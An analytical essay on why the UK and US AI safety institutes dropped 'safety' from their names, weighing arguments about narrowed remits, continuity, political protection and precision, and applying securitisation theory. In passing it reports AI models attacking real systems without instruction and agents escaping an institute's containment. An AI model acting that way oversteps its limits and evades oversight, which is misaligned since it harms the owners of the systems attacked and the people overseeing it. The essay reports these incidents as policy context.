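Britain and the United States, the two governments that removed "safety" from the name, also played down fairness and the social effects of AI, at least at first, while India kept "safety" and made bias one of its main subjects. With so few cases, this only suggests a link between name and priorities. In each of the first two countries, the same ministers changed the name and the priorities together, so the word itself may have had no effect.

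## What the renamings signalled: four arguments tested

Outsiders disagreed about what the British institute's new name meant, though most were reacting to the same press release. TechRadar's headline was *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity*. Thian, in *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute*, saw a move away from building reliable and ethical systems and towards fighting crime. Bhatti, in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, thought the government was "doubling down" on narrow risks when it should have founded an "AI Solutions Institute" to help people use AI. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in a policy database, attributes the new name to a broader mandate covering both safety and security.

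Most of the disagreement in Britain and America involves four arguments: that the governments abandoned part of the work, that little changed, that officials dropped "safety" to protect the institutes, and that "security" was the more accurate word. Some of these can be true together. For example, a minister could cut an institute's remit, choose an accurate name for the remaining work and please the US government at the same time.

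### Narrowing

1. The institutes were responsible for bias, rights and public accountability as well as for dangerous capabilities.
2. The governments removed those subjects when they changed the names.
3. Nobody else in government took them over.
4. Therefore the new names mark the abandonment of that work.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which works on the social effects of AI, made the British version of this argument on the day of the announcement. In The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, he said the government risked leaving "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed". He pointed to scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain, and warned that inaction might turn the public against AI. Andrew Dudfield of Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, called the change a "downgrade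 of ethical considerations".

The technology department told UKTN (2025) that bias and freedom of speech "have never been priorities for the Institute". But Rishi Sunak had promised in 2023 that the institute would explore "all the risks", starting with "social harms like bias and misinformation".

The department's better reply was that it was still tackling bias by supporting regulators and the market. Birtwistle found it unclear whether there was a real plan. A regulator can act against a biased recruitment tool that a company already uses, but it probably cannot examine a model before release, whereas UK AISI often can.

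If the narrowing argument is right, the old vocabulary should have disappeared, projects should have ended and the people who ran them should have left. There is good evidence only for the change in vocabulary. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa (2025) compared the institute's public wording before and after the renaming. "Societal impacts" had become "societal resilience", and references to "unequal outcomes" and "public accountability" had been removed.

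Rachovitsa, a human rights lawyer, went further and wrote in November 2025 that both institutes "now focus only on security risks". That was too strong even then, since UK AISI had opened its fund for alignment research four months earlier. She also thought UK AISI's research agenda left little room for work on human influence, but in June 2026 the institute published a benchmark under that heading. She defined AI security as protecting systems from outside threats, which has never been the institute's main work.

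Khlaaf (2025), writing as chief AI scientist of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, objected for a different reason. She worried that the British institute's partnership with the defence laboratory would lead to superficial checks "under the banner of security", which would clear AI models for military use before they were ready. She wanted evaluators whom industry partnerships could not influence. Her concern was accountability, and her statement doesn't mention bias or rights. Britain's agreement with Anthropic on the same day gave her some reason to worry. But the institute's later conduct doesn't look much like superficial checking. It has reported gaps in the models it tested and published an account of its own failed containment.

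In America, the argument's main advocate is Paulo Carvão, a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School. The day after Lutnick's announcement, Carvão (2025) described it as a change of emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". A month later, in *Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics*, Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025) contrasted two visions of AI governance, one stressing long-term risk and public accountability and the other stressing speed and competitiveness. They thought Lutnick had chosen the second.

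Carvão and his co-authors had two pieces of evidence. The first was that OpenAI asked the government in March 2025 to reimagine the institute as a "single, efficient 'front door'" for companies, and Lutnick made the centre the industry's main point of contact in June. The second was their analysis of the 10,068 public comments on the AI Action Plan. About 41% of the submissions from large technology companies supported what they call accelerationism, while close to 94% of those from civil society focused on the public interest, responsible AI and safety.

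The comments are good evidence that Lutnick's priorities were closer to the companies' than to civil society's, but weak evidence that the centre gave anything up. Carvão and colleagues list the old institute's core missions as standard measurements for frontier AI, international coordination and the science of testing. Bias isn't on the list, so the American institute had less work on bias to abandon than the British one. NIST's removal of "AI fairness" from the consortium's research agreement is stronger evidence, but it concerns the consortium's outside members rather than the centre itself.

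The companies' motives have also become harder to judge. By June 2026, OpenAI was asking the government to give the centre more resources and responsibilities. A company might want this because it values good testing, or because it prefers a friendly federal tester to fifty state regulators.

The British government narrowed the institute's stated remit, at least on bias. The American evidence is mostly about priorities elsewhere in government.

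### Continuity

1. Both institutes worked mainly on weapons, cyber-attacks and other dangerous capabilities before the change.
2. They carried on with that work afterwards.
3. An institute's work matters more than its name.
4. Therefore the renamings signalled very little.

Ian Hogarth and Peter Kyle argued this for Britain when the name changed. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy lobbying group, made the argument most clearly for the American institute. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, quotes him welcoming "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". The group also wanted Congress to give the centre more money and authority, which is easier to ask for if both parties can claim the centre as their own. Its press release adds that NIST's work on frontier AI began in Trump's first term.

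Carson was more guarded about Britain, expressing a hope about its institute rather than a finding. "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on," he said in February 2025, according to MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*.

The premise that work matters more than names is the easiest to attack, because a name can change the work later. A sociologist who studies discrimination has less reason to apply to an AI Security Institute than to an AI Safety Institute, and someone from signals intelligence has more. After a few years, the staff would be different even if no minister had ordered a change. A name might also affect who works with the institute and how much it keeps secret.

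If this had happened quickly, the two institutes should have had visibly different people and partners by 2026. In Britain, Adam Beaumont came from GCHQ to be interim director but did not stay long, and Jade Leung was chief technology officer under both names. According to Transformer, Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work on OpenAI's models, was still "head of AI safety" at the American centre in July 2026, more than a year after it dropped "safety" from its name. A few senior careers can't settle the matter, though. Figures on who applied, by field, before and after February 2025 would be a much better test.

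American partnerships also lasted. Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI, agreed to work with the institute in February 2025, when the institute's name still included "safety". The resulting test, DualChem, came out in October 2026, after the institute had been renamed twice. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes it as 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. Scale ran it on about 30 frontier models, which usually answered a question even when they recognised that it might be dangerous.

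Rachovitsa reports that the United States took no part in the international network's second and third joint testing exercises, while Britain helped to lead both. The director of South Korea's institute said in response to the two governments' new policies, "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear."

UK AISI's technical work has therefore largely continued as before. CAISI's testing has too, but the centre's standing has changed. Transformer points out that OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their 2026 models list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI and none found by CAISI. CAISI's testers may be running much the same experiments as in 2024, while fewer people outside the centre can see the results or have to act on them.

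### Political protection

1. The Trump administration disliked "AI safety" and might have closed an institute with that name.
2. Officials who wanted the work to continue removed the word for that reason.
3. Removing it helped the institute to survive.
4. Therefore the renaming was a way of protecting the work.

This is the most charitable account of the American change, and the hardest to verify. There is plenty of evidence that people thought the institute was in danger. In 2025 Brookings, a Washington think tank, urged the new administration to make it a permanent part of the AI Action Plan, which suggests that Brookings did not think its future was secure. The word "safety" had also become a liability. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), published by the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, observed that for some people "AI safety" had come to include emotional harm, "a highly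 partisan issue". It told American policymakers that copying the British name would be fine as long as the work continued.

But five days before Lutnick's announcement, the plan was still to keep the word "safety". Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported the planned name on 29 May, citing two sources, one of whom had seen an early draft of the press release. The draft gave the body largely the same responsibilities as before. If the word was so dangerous, it is odd that officials were still planning to use it. One could reply that somebody more senior then removed it, which would show how dangerous it was. No published document seems to record who made the change or why.

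The argument depends on the motive for the renaming, which Lutnick's statement can't establish. An official who thought the old institute was a nuisance would have complained about censorship and promised to free innovators, but so would one who secretly wanted to save it, because that was what the White House wanted to hear. Testimony from someone involved in the decision, or a memo comparing possible names, would distinguish the two motives, but neither has become public.

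The closest case to a friendly renaming is a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in late 2024, before Trump returned to office. According to MacKenzie, it would have renamed the institute the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. By 2026 Obernolte was trying to establish the centre in law and increase its funding. So a politician could want both a stronger institute and a name without "safety" in it. This makes the protective motive believable, but it doesn't show that the same motive was behind Lutnick's press release, which Obernolte didn't write.

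After "safety" was removed from its name, the centre survived with steady funding and the support of a House committee and Trump's science adviser, as FedScoop reported. But NIST's outside consortium, which belonged to the same agency, kept "AI Safety" in its name for almost another year and also survived. The consortium was much less conspicuous, so it may just have escaped notice, but its survival weakens the claim that the centre could not have survived with the word in its name.

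The new name also gave limited protection, if any. Collin Burns still lost his job as director, partly because of the administration's antipathy towards Anthropic, according to Transformer. The same article concluded that the centre "isn't under threat" but "has been sidelined".

Trump could not close a British institute, so the British version of this argument would be that Kyle changed the name to stay on good terms with Washington. The timing fits, since Kyle announced the new name three days after JD Vance's speech in Paris, where Britain and the US both declined to sign the summit's declaration. In a comment to UKAuthority, Birtwistle connected the new name with the unsigned declaration, and Rachovitsa writes that Britain was "aligning with the US's new priorities".

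The government said it did not sign because the declaration lacked "practical clarity" on global governance. Three days is also a short time to rename an institute, set up a team with the Home Office and negotiate an agreement with Anthropic, so some of the package must have been ready before Vance spoke. If Kyle was trying to please an administration that disliked talk of AI safety, it is surprising that his department launched the Alignment Project five months later. A reasonable guess, not yet confirmed, is that he wanted a name that would cause less friction without changing the science.

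### Precision

1. "Security" is the ordinary word for protection against people who mean harm.
2. The institute works mainly on harm of that kind.
3. An institute's name should describe its main work.
4. Therefore "security" is the more accurate name.

This was the main reason Kyle gave for the new name. In his letter to the Commons science committee, he also claimed that it brought the government "into line with public expectations of an organisation like the Institute".

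The Center for AI Policy accepted his use of the word but objected to the result. It noted that the weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child abuse named in the announcement all have "a clear perpetrator". There is no perpetrator when a model malfunctions while running a water supply or an electricity grid. The group argued that studying only misuse is like worrying about who the pilot is and ignoring whether the aeroplane is safe.

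Kyle could answer that his letter covered the aeroplane too, since it counted risks from the models themselves. But that would defeat his argument that "security" is the sharper word, because if it includes a system that goes wrong by itself, it covers everything that "safety" covered in the founding paper except the social harms. The distinction matters in practice because, according to Qi and colleagues, conflating the two can leave one set of goals "on the back burner".

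The word "security" has since come to fit a little better. In July 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic attacked real systems without being instructed to, and the people whose systems were attacked needed ordinary computer security. "Security" is a fair name for the half of the problem that involves defending against out-of-control models, but it still poorly describes the other half, which is finding out why the models attacked.

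Computer scientists have an older objection, that "AI security" already means protecting AI systems from attackers. If the new name were precise, readers who knew little else about the institute should have made similar guesses about its work. But TechRadar guessed cyber security, the OECD's analyst guessed a wider remit, and people who commented on the institute's LinkedIn page thought "security" too narrow for subjects such as transparency and bias. In Kyle's defence, the old name also misled people, some of whom expected an AI Safety Institute to work on hate speech and others on killer robots. Finding out which name misleads more would take a cheap experiment that asks comparable groups of people what each institute does.

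This account can't explain the American change, because the name Lutnick announced contains neither "safety" nor "security". "Standards" describes part of what a NIST centre does, and "innovation" describes what the administration hoped would follow.

The second American renaming does have an official explanation, which on its face is an argument from precision. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) quotes the order's claim that the new term "more appropriately captures the promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities" of the technology. But researchers already used the term for something else, so the order made federal language less precise.

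### Securitisation

The four arguments are all about whether a name matches an institute's work. Some scholars of international relations would ask what calling something a security matter allows a minister to do.

Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out this theory in 1998 and called the process securitisation. A political actor presents an issue as a threat to the survival of something people value, such as a nation. If the audience accepts this, the actor can justify urgent and exceptional measures that would be rejected in ordinary debate. A government may then be able to act in secret, or take powers that parliament would normally refuse. The threat may be real or imaginary, since the theory is about whether people are persuaded.

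Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, applied the theory to the United States. They used a version, adapted from Rhinard and colleagues, that distinguishes three ways of talking about a danger:

| | Threat | Risk | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What speakers describe | direct harm to something valued | conditions that might lead to harm | something people can measure and adjust |
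| What they propose | defence against an outside enemy | better management and resilience | a balance against other goods |
| What it justifies | secrecy and unconstrained action | precautions and safety margins | trade-offs |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells coded 25 texts by officials, scientists and journalists. In President Biden's 2023 order on AI, 20.32% of the coded passages concerned regulation and 1.60% militarisation. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, the figures were 3.34% and 10.67%, and the report referred to China 696 times. Both documents are about AI and national security, but the order treats AI mostly as a risk to manage and the report treats it mostly as a contest with an enemy. They suspect that an agency's job shapes its language, and perhaps the party in power does too, though they call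 the evidence on parties inconclusive.

They don't think security talk is always harmful. If the American government makes companies guard their models' weights because it fears Chinese spies, the same protections keep out criminals, and everyone benefits. They see a danger that rivalry with China becomes the only goal and the two countries race.

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) takes a more pessimistic view of that race, arguing that once policymakers equate leadership in AI with national security, they treat open policy choices as questions of national survival and begin to see regulation as surrender. The 1998 theory suggests that a successful appeal to security leads to more state control, whereas this argument predicts less. Lutnick's statement fits the second prediction, since he promised dominance and deregulation, but oddly he also complained that others had abused the phrase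 "national security".

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, looked at the words around "safety" in official texts from the European Union, the United States and China between 2023 and 2025. They moved a window of 15 words along each text and recorded which terms appeared in it together. To find pairs that occur together more often than chance would produce, they used a measure called normalised pointwise mutual information. The usual formula is:

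$$\text{NPMI}(x,y)=\frac{\ln\dfrac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}}{-\ln p(x,y)}$$

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain the word x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both words. A score of 0 means that the words appear together only as often as they would by chance, and 1 means that they always appear together. Suppose 100 of 1,000 windows contain "safety", 50 contain "robustness" and 20 contain both. By chance, five would contain both, so the score is ln 4 divided by −ln 0.02, or about 0.35.

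In the American texts, the closest neighbours of "safety" were "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342). In the European texts they were "health" (0.517) and "security" (0.319). In the Chinese texts, the closest neighbour of *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments use the same vocabulary but govern AI as a system to optimise in America, a product that needs a certificate in Europe, and part of the social order in China.

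The study included no British texts, and its American ones include Biden's order, which Trump revoked. Its result is still relevant to the renamings. If American officials already used "safety" to mean that a system works reliably, then dropping the word removed an engineering idea from the name, and the national security work could continue without it.

Securitisation theory offers a fairly easy way to check whether the governments had turned AI into a security matter. If they had, their institutes should have published less after 2025, and officials should have taken unusual measures with less open debate.

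UK AISI doesn't fit this argument. It is the institute that put "security" in its name, and Kyle warned of enemies who would use AI against Britain's "institutions, democratic values and way of life". But he announced only a research team and more testing, and asked for no exceptional powers. The institute has continued to publish since then, including about its own agents' misbehaviour. It withholds some findings, as it did under its old name, and nobody outside knows whether it now withholds a larger share.

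The American centre, with neither word in its name, fits much better, but only from the summer of 2026. In its first year as CAISI, it published evaluations of Chinese models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal story, reports that the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, and other officials then told the centre to stop publishing model assessments while they put Trump's June executive order into effect. The centre kept testing internally. The story also reports that White House officials had the centre take down an announcement about its work with Microsoft, Google and xAI, and that a national security memo left it out of the section on AI threats.

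The administration also took unusual measures. MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* reports that it forced Anthropic to suspend access to the models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. In August, five Democratic senators objected to what they called a "black-box" process and asked for an unclassified explanation, with a classified annex if necessary. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the cyber director's office declined to hand over key documents about the voluntary testing framework, although the government had reached an agreement with a non-profit that had sued for them.

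Britain and the United States faced the same model, Mythos, which could carry out serious cyber-attacks. A government has good reason to keep quiet about how, but UK AISI published findings on the model within six days, while the US government stopped publishing. The models' increased danger therefore can't explain the difference alone. Who was in charge seems to explain more. Britain let a civilian institute with the Prime Minister's attention decide what to release, while the American civilian centre was losing an argument with security officials. Some people in the administration resented Cairncross for this, and thought that the order gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

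The American silence was only partial. The centre still issued its guidance on AI agents in October, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that members of a consortium group on monitoring and containing agents had commented on it. Scale published DualChem the same month and withheld the questions so that no model could train on them. The public mainly lost the centre's own judgements of particular models, which are what a customer, a senator or a foreign government would most want to read.
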